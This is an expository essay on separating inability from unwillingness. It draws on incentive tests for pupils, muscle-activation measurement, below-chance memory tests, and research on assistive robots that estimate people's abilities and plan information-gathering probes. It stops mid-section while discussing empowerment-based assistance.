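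A person's capacity can be higher or lower than what they do in daily life. A woman who can't climb a standard flight of stairs in a clinic has low capacity for climbing, but she may use a stairlift to move between floors at home every day. Another woman may climb the clinic's stairs easily but never go upstairs at home, because her staircase is steep and has no rail, because she thinks she would fall, or because nothing upstairs interests her.

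Neither measure is quite the ability that an assistant needs to know. If each is expressed as a rate, the three quantities are:

- Capacity: how often she would succeed if she tried in the clinic.
- Ability at home: how often she would succeed if she tried in her own house.
- Performance: how often she actually gets upstairs at home.

A person's performance at home equals their ability there multiplied by how often they try. Suppose a woman succeeds on 90% of her attempts to climb stairs in the clinic (her capacity) but gets upstairs at home on only 10% of days (her performance). She might try on half of all days and succeed on a fifth of those attempts because the steps at home are steep. Or she might succeed as reliably as in the clinic but try on only one day in nine. Her capacity and performance are the same in both cases, but with a handrail she could get upstairs on up to 45% of days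 in the first case, while in the second it would make almost no difference.

An observer who recorded how often each woman tried to climb the stairs, as well as how often she reached the top, could tell the two apart, because the first fails on four days in ten and the second almost never does. If a woman never tries at home, the observer has no attempts to record, and her result in the clinic is evidence that she can or can't climb her own stairs only to the extent that the two staircases are alike.

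## Tests that separate "can't do" from "won't do"

When someone doesn't try something, an observer can give her a better reason to try. Suppose a child leaves a page of sums half finished, and his teacher offers him a prize for finishing the next page. If he finishes it, he can do sums like these and probably could have done the earlier ones. This inference relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that the prize changes how much he wants to finish but not how well he can add. Caplan's gun-to-the-head test relies on the same assumption about a threat.

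Failure is harder to interpret. The child may be unable to do the sums, or he may not care about the prize, or he may be so sure of failing that he doesn't try for it. Let $q$ be the chance that a child who can do the sums would finish them for this prize. If half of the children who left their page unfinished can't do the sums, and those children always fail, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{unable} \mid \text{fails}) = \frac{1}{1+(1-q)}.$$

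If the prize would persuade nine in ten able children to try, a failure raises the probability that a child is unable from 50% to 91%. If it would persuade only one in ten, the probability rises to 53%. Even with an attractive prize, failure is weaker evidence of inability when children underestimate themselves. If half of the able children wrongly think they would fail and so don't try, $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and a failure raises the probability to 65%.

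### A reward for beating the last score

School psychologists use this idea in the "can't do/won't do" assessment, which checks whether a pupil who is doing badly lacks a skill or lacks motivation. Amanda VanDerHeyden, Joseph Witt and Donna Gilbertson studied a version of it as part of the System to Enhance Educational Performance (STEEP), a procedure for deciding which children to evaluate for special education. RTI Network's *Field Studies of RTI Effectiveness System to Enhance Educational Performance (STEEP)* describes the steps. Teachers give every class short reading and mathematics tests at least twice a year, then give the whole class extra practice. A psychologist then assesses pupils still at or below the 16th percentile. Those who lack the skill get about ten minutes of individual teaching a day.

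A worksheet for practitioners, Healey's *Can't Do/Won't Do Assessment*, gives a simple decision rule:

1. The pupil does a short test and gets a baseline score, $B$.
2. The tester offers an incentive for beating that score on a test of similar difficulty. The new score is $I$.
3. The tester calculates the percentage change, $100 \times (I-B)/B$.
4. A rise of at least 15% indicates a lack of motivation, and a smaller rise indicates a lack of skill. If the score rises by at least 15% but is still below the cut score used in screening, the pupil lacks both.

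Suppose a pupil scores 50 at first and 65 with the incentive, and the cut score is 77. The 30% rise shows that he could have done better at first, but he is still 12 points short, so he needs teaching as well as encouragement. Under the rule, a score of 80 with the incentive would have indicated only a lack of motivation, and a score of 55 only a lack of skill.

The rule can give odd results near its boundaries. A pupil who goes from 70 to 78 has improved by only 11%, so under the rule he counts as lacking the skill, even though he has passed the cut score.

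Chance and practice can also raise a second score. Suppose a pupil always tries his hardest, and his scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. His second score would still be at least 15% higher than his first about 16% of the time. If practice from the first test added 3 points to the second, this would happen about 28% of the time. Such rises would be even more common among pupils whom the psychologist assesses because they scored badly, since some of them were just having a bad day. A tester could reduce these errors by giving several tests, offering the reward on only some of them, and varying the order.

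The assessment also reveals little about why a pupil lacks a skill. *Using Direct and Indirect Functional Assessments* (Elliott, Zawoyski and Ayres, 2023) lists five explanations for academic failure that Daly and colleagues proposed in 1997. The pupil may not want to do the work, may not have practised enough, may not have had enough help, may never have had to do the task in that form, or may find it too hard. An incentive tests only the first explanation, and Elliott and colleagues think several often apply at once.

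A lack of skill can cause a lack of motivation. Dufrene, Witt and colleagues (2008), in *Using Brief Assessments to Select Math Fluency and On-task Behavior Interventions*, describe a pupil whose disruptive behaviour nearly disappeared in sessions where the pupil could use a strategy for getting more answers right. A teacher who saw only the disruption might have thought the pupil was unwilling to work.

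### Does the assessment pick the right help?

The best evidence for the assessment is that it can predict which kind of help will work. In a 2004 study that Dufrene and colleagues summarize, Gary Duhon and colleagues used a brief incentive test to classify pupils, then alternated between teaching them the skill and rewarding them for better work. Teaching helped the pupils classified as lacking skill, and rewards helped those classified as lacking motivation.

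The second group's result is less impressive than it sounds, because these pupils had already responded to a reward once. The incentive test did not guarantee that teaching would help the first group, so their result is more informative.

*Development and Validation of a Process for Screening Referrals to Special Education* (VanDerHeyden, Witt and Naquin, 2003) tested an entire screening procedure, called Problem Validation Screening, on all first and second graders at a school and compared its results with a more intensive assessment. Vanderheyden's 2001 dissertation, *Comparison of Four Screening Procedures for Identifying Students for Special Education*, found that the procedure predicted more accurately than three alternatives, whether academic problems were common or rare in a classroom.

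After five schools adopted STEEP, they evaluated fewer children for special education, and 69.5% of those evaluated qualified, up from a little over half. This suggests that the schools were wasting fewer evaluations. But the teams that decided who qualified also relied more on STEEP data than before, so their decisions are not an independent check on STEEP. Neither set of results shows how often the incentive step alone classifies a pupil correctly.

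### Paying pupils just before a test

Incentives can also show whether a group's low score reflects low ability. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, tested this in the United States and Shanghai with questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that has no consequences for the pupils who take it. In 2012, Shanghai ranked first in mathematics and the United States ranked 36th.

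In an experiment described in a 2017 working paper, Gneezy and colleagues gave tenth-grade pupils 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions and randomly assigned some of them to be paid. Each paid American pupil received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills just before the test and lost a dollar for every wrong or missing answer. Paid pupils in Shanghai received 90 renminbi on similar terms. Because nobody knew about the money in advance, it couldn't have made anyone study harder. Each pupil took the test only once, so practice can't explain the difference between paid and unpaid pupils.

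| | United States | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 2 | 4 |
| Pupils | 447 | 656 |
| Average score without payment, out of 25 | 10.22 | 20.50 |
| Effect of payment | 1.34 more correct answers | No significant change |

Gneezy's 2018 registry entry for the experiment lists the sample sizes and the scores achieved without payment. The American gain was very unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 2.0 questions).

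In the working paper, many American pupils who weren't paid stopped answering in the second half of the test. Payment raised the share of those later questions that pupils attempted by about 10 percentage points. It also raised the share of attempted questions that they got right by about 4 points, so they weren't only guessing more.

Payment led both weak and strong pupils to attempt more questions, but their scores rose by different amounts. Pupils whose earlier results predicted a score below about 10.7 gained 0.76 questions, which could easily be chance, while the others gained 2.45. The extra attempts show that the money did motivate the weaker pupils, so their small gain is better evidence of inability than an ordinary failure would be. It isn't conclusive, because the data are also consistent with a gain of nearly two questions, and a larger payment might have raised their scores more.

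The result from Shanghai is harder to interpret, because pupils there answered nearly every question even without payment. Gneezy and colleagues think these pupils were already trying about as hard as they could, but perhaps the money didn't appeal to them. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues found in *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures* (2024) that the advantage of money over psychological incentives differs between cultures. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Another possible explanation is that high scores left less room to improve, though the average was 20.5 out of 25. Among the first 280 pupils tested in Shanghai, the highest-scoring school gained the most, which counts against this explanation.

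Some pupils may also have *choked*, doing worse because of the pressure to do well. A pupil who worries about losing each dollar may have less attention left for the mathematics. The payment would then violate the exclusion restriction. The average effect could be zero even if some pupils gained and others lost. Researchers could test for choking by offering rewards of different sizes. Scores that rise with a small reward but fall with a large one would suggest that pressure is doing harm.

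The experiment is good evidence that a low score on a test with no consequences can understate what pupils can do. Paying the Americans closed only about 13% of the 10.28-question gap between the countries in these schools, so the experiment doesn't show that the gap is mostly due to effort. Effort might account for more than that, since \$25 may not have got everyone to try their hardest. The schools also weren't representative of either country.

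Gneezy and colleagues estimated that a similar increase in effort would raise the American PISA score by 22 to 24 points, enough to move the country from 36th to 19th in the 2012 rankings. This estimate compares paid Americans with unpaid pupils elsewhere. If pupils in other countries would also do better for money, the true change in rank could be smaller.

Researchers who can't run an experiment sometimes look for signs of low effort, such as very fast answers or blanks near the end of a test. According to the working paper, these signs are ambiguous, because a pupil may guess quickly when she can't answer the question.

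### Can the muscle give more?

Physiologists can test muscular effort without offering a reward. In the *interpolated twitch technique*, a person tries to contract a muscle as hard as she can, and the tester gives the muscle or its nerve a brief electric shock. The shock makes any idle part of the muscle contract, so the force jumps unless she was already using the whole muscle.

*Comparative Responses of Self‐Regulated Exercise, Thermoregulation, and Neuromuscular Function* describes a typical procedure. The person pushes for three or four seconds, and the tester gives the shock one or two seconds after she starts, when the force has levelled off. Within the next five seconds, the tester gives another shock while the muscle is at rest. The level of *voluntary activation* is

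$$\text{VA} = \left(1-\frac{\text{extra force during the push}}{\text{force from the shock at rest}}\right)\times 100\%.$$

Suppose the woman in the house pushes with her thigh muscles at 200 newtons. A shock adds 10 newtons while she is pushing and produces 50 newtons when her muscles are at rest. Her voluntary activation is $(1-10/50)\times 100 = 80\%$. The title of Huang, Hsu and colleagues' *The Non-linear Relationship between Muscle Voluntary Activation Level and Voluntary Force* (2010) indicates that activation and force don't rise in proportion, so 80% activation doesn't mean she is producing 80% of the force she could.

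If the shock adds no force and her push is still too weak to lift her body up a step, the weakness is in the muscle, and no reward would make that muscle push harder at that moment. Unusually, this technique can provide evidence of inability without an assumption about how much she wanted to succeed. The shock must be strong enough to reach the idle parts of the muscle. In the strength-training study *Effects of Low‐Load Blood‐Flow Restriction Training Versus High‐Load Resistance Training*, researchers raised the current until the force stopped increasing, then used a current 20% higher.

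If the shock adds force, the muscle could have produced more, but the test can't show why it didn't. She may have been holding back on purpose or afraid of pain. The signal from her brain may also have been too weak, as can happen after a stroke, in which case she can't use the spare strength however hard she tries. *Determining voluntary activation in synergistic muscles* describes voluntary activation as reflecting the *ability* of the brain and spinal cord to drive the muscle. Low activation therefore doesn't by itself show that someone is unwilling.

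*Voluntary activation failure is detectable in some myositis patients* found incomplete muscle activation in some people whose thighs were still weak from myositis, an inflammation of the muscles. It also cites similar findings in chronic fatigue syndrome and fibromyalgia. A patient can therefore have a diseased muscle and also fail to activate it fully.

Practice and encouragement matter in this test too. According to the myositis study, healthy people can reliably reach full activation if they have practised and can see how hard they are pushing. *Spinal excitability is increased in the torque-depressed isometric steady state* reports that participants were encouraged aloud, shown their force as they pushed, and required to reach at least 95% activation. Low activation on a first attempt may therefore show only that the person is new to the task. Even full activation of a strong thigh muscle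 wouldn't prove that the woman can climb her stairs, since climbing also requires balance and a knee that doesn't give way.

### Scores too low to be guesses

Sometimes a person does worse on a test than someone who knew nothing would. Suppose a man looks at 50 pictures and later says he can't remember any of them. The tester shows him 50 pairs, each with one picture he has seen and one new one, and asks him to pick the one he has seen. If he really remembers nothing, he has to guess and should get about 25 right.

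Suppose he gets only 15 right. The probability of a score that low or lower by guessing is

$$P(X\le 15)=\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{50}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{50}\approx 0.0033,$$

or about 1 in 300. A better explanation is that he recognized some of the pictures and picked the other one. For example, if he recognized 20, answered all of those wrongly and guessed the remaining 30, he would get 15 right on average. Choosing the wrong answer that consistently takes the same knowledge as choosing the right one.

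The score is strong evidence that he remembered something, but weaker evidence that he meant to deceive anyone. He might have misunderstood the instructions and picked the new picture whenever he was sure which one he had seen. Rare scores also turn up by chance when many people take the test. If 10,000 people say they remember nothing, 100 of them are pretending, and half of the pretenders score 15 or less, then 50 pretenders will score that low, but so will about 33 honest guessers. Only about 60% of those low scorers would be pretending.

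A score near 25 doesn't show that he remembers nothing, because he could hide his knowledge by tossing a coin for each pair. Someone who knows how the test works has good reason to do this. The method can work even if he doesn't try to succeed, but only if he answers and avoids the right answer more often than he would by guessing.

No similar test exists for climbing stairs. A person has to recognize the right picture to avoid it reliably, but she can stay downstairs whether or not she can climb. However many days the woman spends on the ground floor, her record can't reveal a hidden ability the way a worse-than-chance score can.

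### When someone has already said no

An incentive strong enough to make failure informative may also be strong enough to make someone accept harm. In the earlier case where the woman always gets to the studio but in severe pain, she values being there at 5 and each climb at −8. A payment of 4 would make the climb worthwhile, since $5+4-8=1$. Her success would show only that she can climb if she puts up with severe pain, but an assistant might conclude from it that she doesn't need a lift.

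The size of the incentive should therefore depend on how much effort the definition of ability allows. A larger reward makes her failure stronger evidence that she can't climb at all, but it makes her success weaker evidence that she can climb comfortably.

Raising the offer after she has declined also puts pressure on her, especially if she depends on the person making it. A teacher is somewhat justified in pressing a pupil, because he needs to learn to read and a wrong diagnosis could leave him without suitable teaching for a year. The woman has no duty to use her studio, and she may have declined for reasons she doesn't want to explain.

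Some tests also work only if the person taking them doesn't know their purpose. Gneezy and colleagues told pupils beforehand only that they would take part in an experiment on decision-making, and a university ethics board approved the study. A tester who explained below-chance scoring in advance would show anyone who wanted to fake inability how to avoid detection. This secrecy is easier to defend in a short test with no lasting consequences than in someone's home, where a person who discovers that a friendly offer was a test may trust the next offer less.

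## Assistants that estimate ability and probe for it

Teachers and clinicians can set time aside for a test, but a household assistant has to learn what a person can do while it helps her. Some assistants only watch, while others use *probes*, actions they take partly or wholly to learn about her abilities or wishes.

### Counting successes and failures

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, designed a robot that estimates a person's goal and her abilities together. They used a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model of decision-making in which some facts are hidden from the robot. The robot assigns a probability to each possibility, updates these as it watches, and uses them to plan. In their version, called TICC-POMDP, the hidden facts are what the person wants, how often she succeeds at each action, and how capable she thinks the robot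 is.

An ordinary transition function mixes a person's abilities with the workings of the world. Lee and colleagues separated them:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{\tilde a}P(s'\mid s,\tilde a)\,P(\tilde a\mid a).$$

Here $a$ is the action she attempts in state $s$, $\tilde a$ is its outcome (success or failure), and $s'$ is the next state. The first factor describes the world, which the robot already understands. The second is her ability, which the robot estimates by counting. If $n_S$ is the number of successes at an action and $n_F$ the number of failures, the estimate is

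$$P(\text{success}\mid a)=\frac{n_S}{n_S+n_F}.$$

The counts start with imaginary experience that represents the robot's initial beliefs, called a Dirichlet prior. If they start at ten successes and no failures, the estimate is $10/12$, or 83%, after two real failures and 50% after ten.

In the experiments, the robot initially assumed that the person could do everything, and it changed its estimate for an action only when it observed an attempt and the outcome. A robot that started with ten imaginary successes on the stairs would be just as confident that the woman could climb them after a year of watching her stay downstairs. If it also treated her choices as evidence, it would again need an estimate of how much she wanted to go up.

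Where people do try things, learning their abilities also helps a robot infer their goals. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% estimate that a shopper needs cleaning fluid, and expects her to take it on 60% of her turns if she needs it and can pick it up. After three turns in which she doesn't take it, the estimate falls to 6% if the robot assumes she can pick it up. If the robot has learned that she can't, the estimate stays at 50%, because she would have left the fluid on the shelf whether or not she needed it.

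### Shopping with a robot

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on simulated shoppers who could pick up only some kinds of item. The robot had five rounds to learn, followed by five rounds of evaluation. Over 50 runs of each set-up, it consistently earned more reward than a standard robot that inferred goals but did not model abilities.

They then recruited 28 people to shop with a real robot arm. Only the person knew the shopping list, and she couldn't tell the robot what was on it. The rules stopped her from picking up the cleaning fluid, and the robot couldn't pick up the sweets. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, and she couldn't see which, so she chose a good one 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the robot. In each of the five rounds, the pair had a new list of eight or nine items and six turns each to complete it.

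Half of the participants worked with the new robot and half with the standard one. Lee and colleagues excluded four people whose answers to a check question contradicted the set-up. In the last three rounds, people with the new robot earned significantly more reward on average ($p = 0.002$), although only the fourth round showed a significant difference on its own. They also reported more trust in the robot ($p = 0.037$), but trust was one of four survey questions, and the result would not have met the stricter threshold that Lee and colleagues applied to the rewards. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they felt that the robot understood what they could do.

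The study is reasonable evidence that the whole system works better than one that ignores ability. It can't show how much of the gain came from estimating the person's abilities, because the new robot was also rewarded for teaching people about its own abilities. Some of the gain may have come from people learning to leave the robot the jobs it was good at.

Two features of the study also made abilities easier to learn. The list kept changing, so people needed different items from round to round. Participants could signal that they wanted an item but couldn't pick it up, and the robot's model treats such a signal as a failed attempt. This separates inability from unwillingness, as long as people know their own abilities and report them honestly. In the study, the experimenters had told participants exactly what they could do, and participants earned more if the robot understood them. A woman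 who has wrongly concluded that she can't climb would send the same signal, and the robot would record a failed attempt although she hadn't tried.

### Learning from simulated disabilities

In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot that helps people only with what they can't do themselves, because unneeded help can be intrusive and deprive them of practice. They built a simulated home in which a computer-controlled user makes breakfast, tidies a room or makes coffee. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe the user's abilities: how high she can reach, how much weight she can lift, and how well she can open, close, switch on and switch off objects.

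They trained the helper in two stages:

1. A neural network watches the last few steps, including whether the user's latest action succeeded, and estimates both her current goal and her six abilities. In training, every example comes with the true goal and the true abilities.
2. A second network learns by trial and error what to do with these estimates. It earns 20 points for completing one of the user's goals, but it loses 30 if she could have completed that goal herself.

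The helper therefore loses 10 points overall by giving unneeded help. If $u$ is the probability that the user can't complete a goal herself, the expected score for completing it is $20-30(1-u)$, ignoring small deductions for time. This is positive when $u$ is greater than one third, so the size of the penalty determines how sure the helper has to be that she can't complete the goal herself.

Cao and colleagues tested the helper in ten kitchens it had never seen:

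| Helper | Tasks completed | Helped when the user needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| A language model, GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 38.1% |
| Smart Help after its first training phase, without ability estimates | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| Smart Help after its first training phase, with ability estimates | 41.9% | 41.2% |
| Full Smart Help | 48.3% | 50.6% |
| A search program that knew the true goal | 59.3% | 67.8% |

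The ability estimates raised the completion rate by 4.5 percentage points after the first phase, which is small enough that it could be chance. The penalty for unneeded help had to come late in training. A helper trained with the penalty from the start completed only 18.1% of tasks, presumably because it learned to avoid helping before it had learned how to help.

Cao and colleagues also scored how much of the help was necessary. The full system scored 0.498, compared with 0.455 for a version that trained for just as long without the penalty. The difference is in the expected direction but hard to interpret, because the full system and several others have scores higher than their share of tasks completed, which is impossible under the formula they give.

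Training the first network on real people would require labels for what each person wanted at every moment and what she was able to do, which is the information the assistant is supposed to infer. A designer could train it in simulation and then use it in a real home, but it would interpret people as though they behaved like the simulated users, who kept working on their tasks and failed visibly. If a woman never approached the stairs, the network would have to rely on how often simulated users with her habits were disabled, a frequency the designer chose.

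The test also left out every combination of task and abilities in which the user could have finished alone. The results therefore don't show how often the helper would bother such a user, for example a woman who can climb but has no interest in the studio.

Newer assistants also depend on visible difficulty. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots can watch people in simulated homes and step in only when someone is stuck. Searching for an object or repeatedly failing at an action is a sign of being stuck. Some of the simulated people are children or wheelchair users. The best system intervened correctly 36.6% of the time and completed the task correctly 14.4% of the time, while vision-language models used on their own stayed below 12.1% and 3.8%. Current systems therefore struggle to help even when the difficulty is visible, and a person who gave up on a task years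 ago no longer looks stuck.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) sorts assistants by whether they know the person's goal and how she will act, but knowing either of these is different from knowing what she could do.

### Nudging drivers to see how they react

An assistant that learns too little by watching can act to produce more evidence. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for robots to plan such actions, and applies it to a self-driving car that needs to know whether a nearby driver is paying attention. While the car stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers look much the same. If it edges towards the other driver's lane, an attentive driver reacts and a distracted one may not.

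The car chooses actions by how much they should reduce its uncertainty. Write $b_t$ for its beliefs at time $t$ and $H(b_t)$ for the uncertainty in them, in bits. The reward for information is

$$H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the car assigns equal probability to both kinds of driver, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If it stays in its lane and both kinds would behave identically, its uncertainty stays at 1 bit. If it edges over, and 90% of attentive drivers but only 20% of distracted ones would brake, its uncertainty falls to about 0.60 bits on average, a reduction of about 0.40 bits. The car adds this reduction to its ordinary reward for driving well, so that it still tries to avoid collisions while it probes.

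Sadigh and colleagues tried the method in three simulated situations: edging into a lane, braking in front of another car, and creeping into an intersection. In all three, the car's estimates were more accurate with the method than when it only watched, and watching alone sometimes led to the wrong conclusion. They also reported a significant advantage in a study with real drivers, some of whom they distracted with cellphones.

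The method predicts how each kind of driver will react by giving each a different reward function. Sadigh and colleagues represented distracted drivers as caring less about collisions. But a person looking at her phone doesn't want to crash. She is temporarily less able to notice the other car, and the model represents this as a difference in what she wants. This may predict her driving well enough, and it does little harm when a self-driving car only needs to stay out of her way. An assistant that tried to satisfy the inferred preferences, however, would badly misunderstand what she wants.

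The car's model also allowed only two explanations, that the driver was attentive or that she was distracted. A driver who saw the car but refused to give way might hold her speed, and the model would classify her as distracted. Her reaction shows whether she was paying attention only if her willingness to yield is already known.

### Steering people towards revealing choices

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, September 2026) describes a robot that steers people into situations where their next action will reveal their goal. The robot has a list of possible goals and examples of how a person might pursue each one. It then looks for *critical decision points*, states where people with different goals would do different things next.

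In their main experiment, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. For example, salad and stew share many ingredients. The robot fetches the shared ones first but doesn't put them in the pan or the bowl. The person then has to put the kale in one or the other, and her choice reveals the meal. The robot chooses each action by considering whether it would be useful for many meals and how much the robot is likely to learn from her response.

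A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted any. In simulations, Ghose and colleagues counted how many extra steps each method caused:

| Method | Extra steps per meal |
|---|---|
| Steering towards decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximizing information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Steering towards decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
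| Inferring the goal without steering | 11.0 |

The robot that maximized information often committed to ingredients that didn't belong in the meal, and learning quickly is of little use if the probes interfere with the task. In two demonstrations with a real robot, the new method took one extra step in the first and three in the second, while the other methods took between seven and ten.

They also tested the robot in a game of hide-and-seek, in which it looked for a hider who followed one of several secret routes. In a real room it caught the hider after 27 moves on average. A robot that searched at random took 39 more moves, and one that simply chased the hider took 24 more.

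These differences are large, but they come from people who behaved as the robot expected. The simulated cooks followed the programmed recipes, and one of the researchers played the human in the demonstrations with real robots. Ghose and colleagues assumed that people make no mistakes, keep the same goal throughout, and can carry out every step of every recipe.

### Whether such probes reveal ability

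Because of this last assumption, the cooking robot can mistake an inability for a goal. Suppose the woman wants stew but can't reach the pan at the back of the stove, so she puts the kale in the bowl, hoping to move it later. The robot concludes that she is making salad. The related *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) models people who may switch goals partway through. When its guide robot sees a pedestrian turn towards an unexpected café, it infers that he has a new destination. He might instead have turned because he couldn't manage the steps ahead.

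The mathematics would let a robot predict what people with different abilities, as well as different goals, would do, and look for states where these predictions differ. But the foot of the stairs would be a poor place to watch the woman, because she would stay down if she lacked either the ability or the interest to go up.

A better probe would put something the assistant is sure she wants, such as her reading glasses, in the studio. If she doesn't fetch them, she probably can't make the climb. Children used the same logic when they put a puppet's favourite treat on the tall box, and it would probably work here. But the assistant would be tricking her in her own home, and she could fall.

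Probing can be dangerous in driving too. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a robot car started to change lanes or sped up to test whether other drivers would yield. Without guidance about when this was safe, it probed when it was close to other cars and moving fast, and had significantly more near misses than a car that probed only when it had enough room or time.

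### When a probe is worth its cost

*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that estimate a user's goals and capabilities and plan several steps ahead. Such an assistant can take an action whose only benefit is better information for a later decision, which an assistant that weighs only immediate advantages and disadvantages would never do.

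Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the woman is unable to climb or is able but unwilling. A stairlift is worth 10 if she is unable, on the assumption that she would then use the studio, and −6 if she is unwilling, because it narrows her staircase for nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0. Installing the lift at once is worth

$$0.5\times 10-0.5\times 6=2.$$

A perfect probe would tell the assistant which is true, so it would install the lift only if she needed it. If the probe costs 1, this plan is worth

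$$0.5\times 10-1=4.$$

Real probes are less reliable. Suppose the assistant offers her a short trial of a lift, and 70% of unable people accept but so do 20% of unwilling ones. Some unable people refuse because they dislike being tested, or because past failures have convinced them that nothing will help. If the assistant installs a lift only when she accepts, the plan is worth

$$0.5\times 0.7\times 10-0.5\times 0.2\times 6-1=1.9.$$

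This is slightly less than the value of installing the lift at once, because the trial improves the decision by 0.9 but costs 1. The trial would be worthwhile if more than 72% of unable people accepted, or if it cost less than 0.9.

The answer also depends on how sure the assistant was to begin with:

| Probability that she is unable | Install at once | Offer a trial, install if she accepts | Perfect probe |
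|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.8 | −0.56 | 1 |
| 30% | −1.2 | 0.26 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 1.08 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 4 |

With these figures, the trial is the best of the realistic options only when the probability is between about 27% and 49%. Below that range the assistant should do nothing, and above it the assistant should install the lift. The range is narrow because the trial is unreliable. A perfectly reliable trial would be worth running anywhere from 10% to 83%.

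### Watching, asking, trying and removing a barrier

The assistant has at least four ways to find out more:

| Probe | What it can show | What can mislead the assistant | Cost to the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Her ability, if she ever tries the stairs | She may never try | Less privacy and a longer wait for help |
| Ask her | Both her ability and her interest | She may be mistaken, polite or resigned | A few minutes, or more if it keeps asking |
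| Offer a short trial of a lift | Whether she wants an easier way up | Able people may accept, and unable people may refuse | Some time and perhaps embarrassment |
| Install a lift that it can remove | Whether she uses the studio once it is easy to reach | She may need months to regain interest | A narrower staircase for a while |

Watching people works well when they are already acting on their wishes. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) used an online game to compare a robot that predicted a person's next target from her movements with robots that adapted later or not at all. Teams with the predicting robot finished sooner, and people preferred it. But both partners moved at the same speed and could do the same jobs, so only the person's choice of target was unknown. The woman doesn't move towards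 the stairs, so the assistant has no such movement to interpret.

Asking costs the least, and it is the only one of the four that can reveal both things at once. The wording matters. "Would you like a stairlift?" mixes her ability with her interest in the studio, her taste in furniture and her feelings about getting older. The assistant would learn more from two questions, one about what happens when she takes the stairs and one about whether she would use the studio if getting there were easy. Suppose asking costs 0.2, and 60% of unable people say they can't manage the stairs, but so do 10% of unwilling people who want a polite excuse. Installing a lift only for those who say they can't is worth

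$$0.5\times 0.6\times 10-0.5\times 0.1\times 6-0.2=2.5,$$

which is better than the trial or installing at once.

Questions still have drawbacks. Ghose and colleagues point out that detailed questions burden people and that some disabilities make answering hard. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) says that asking people directly what they believe about a robot is intrusive and potentially inefficient. Questions about a failing body are likely to be more intrusive.

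A removable lift is different because it is both a probe and a form of help. Suppose the assistant can remove the lift after a month if nobody has used it, which reduces the loss from an unwanted lift from 6 to 1. If every unable woman starts using it within the month, installing it is worth $0.5\times 10-0.5\times 1=4.5$, more than a perfect probe followed by a permanent lift. If 30% of unable women don't use it during the month and therefore lose it, the plan is still worth 2.85.

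Her trips upstairs still wouldn't show whether she could have climbed, which could matter for her health. If she can climb but stops because of the lift, her legs may weaken until she can't, and the probe would have caused the inability the assistant was trying to detect.

### Pressure and influence

People may accept a probe because of who is offering it. Suppose the woman relies on the assistant for her meals and doesn't want to seem ungrateful. This might raise acceptance of the trial from 70% to 90% among unable people and from 20% to 50% among unwilling ones. Acceptance is then weaker evidence of inability, and the probability that a woman who accepts is unable drops from 78% to 64%. This reduces the value of the trial to 2.0, no more than installing the lift without asking. The calculation also leaves out the discomfort of the unwilling women who felt they had to agree.

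An assistant can reduce this pressure by explaining why it is asking, making the offer once, and letting her return to it later. It should also not let a refusal affect anything else it does for her. Explaining a probe can make it less informative, but that is acceptable because the decision about the staircase is hers anyway.

Designers can build in the opposite incentive by accident. An assistant rewarded for reducing its uncertainty, with no penalty for bothering anyone, has a reason to keep probing as long as it expects to learn something. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged the need for further work on how people would accept being probed. The penalty of 1 in the calculation stands for her time, her privacy and any risk, and someone has to decide how large it should be.

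An assistant can also use what it learns about the woman to influence her. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a self-driving car probes how another driver behaves, then uses what it has learned to change that behaviour. In one scenario it blocks a fast driver so that he moves to the inner lane. A household assistant that knew which offers she finds hard to refuse could use that knowledge to get her to agree to things.

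A probe can even create the preference it seems to reveal. Ghose and colleagues' robot does the general jobs itself, which leaves the person with specific ones and pushes her to commit to a goal early. This is efficient if she has already decided on stew. But if she is still undecided when only the kale is left, she has to choose between the pan and the bowl, and the robot will record her choice as the goal she had from the start.

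## Does maximizing empowerment avoid inferring goals?

Researchers often recommend empowerment because it seems to let an assistant help someone without working out what she wants. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, call it a promising approach to care "that does not require goal inference". Ellis and colleagues describe their kind of assistance as neither making assumptions about a person's goal nor trying to infer it. The reasoning behind such claims is short:

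1. The assistant's objective depends on what a person can bring about, not on what she wants.
2. The assistant can estimate what she can bring about without estimating what she wants.
3. Therefore, it doesn't need to infer her goals.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but whether they are true depends partly on what counts as inferring goals. An assistant could form a belief about what a particular woman wants, such as that she would like to paint this afternoon. It could also rely on an assumption about people in general, such as that most people who own a studio like to use it. Methods based on empowerment can often work without beliefs about what a particular person wants, but they usually need assumptions about what people want in general.

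### Working out what she can do

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the woman in the house can't climb the stairs. It watches her for 20 days, never sees her visit the studio, and then has time for one job. It could install the stairlift, which adds 0.42 bits of empowerment if she can't climb and nothing if she can. Or it could repair a sticking door, which would certainly add 0.25 bits.

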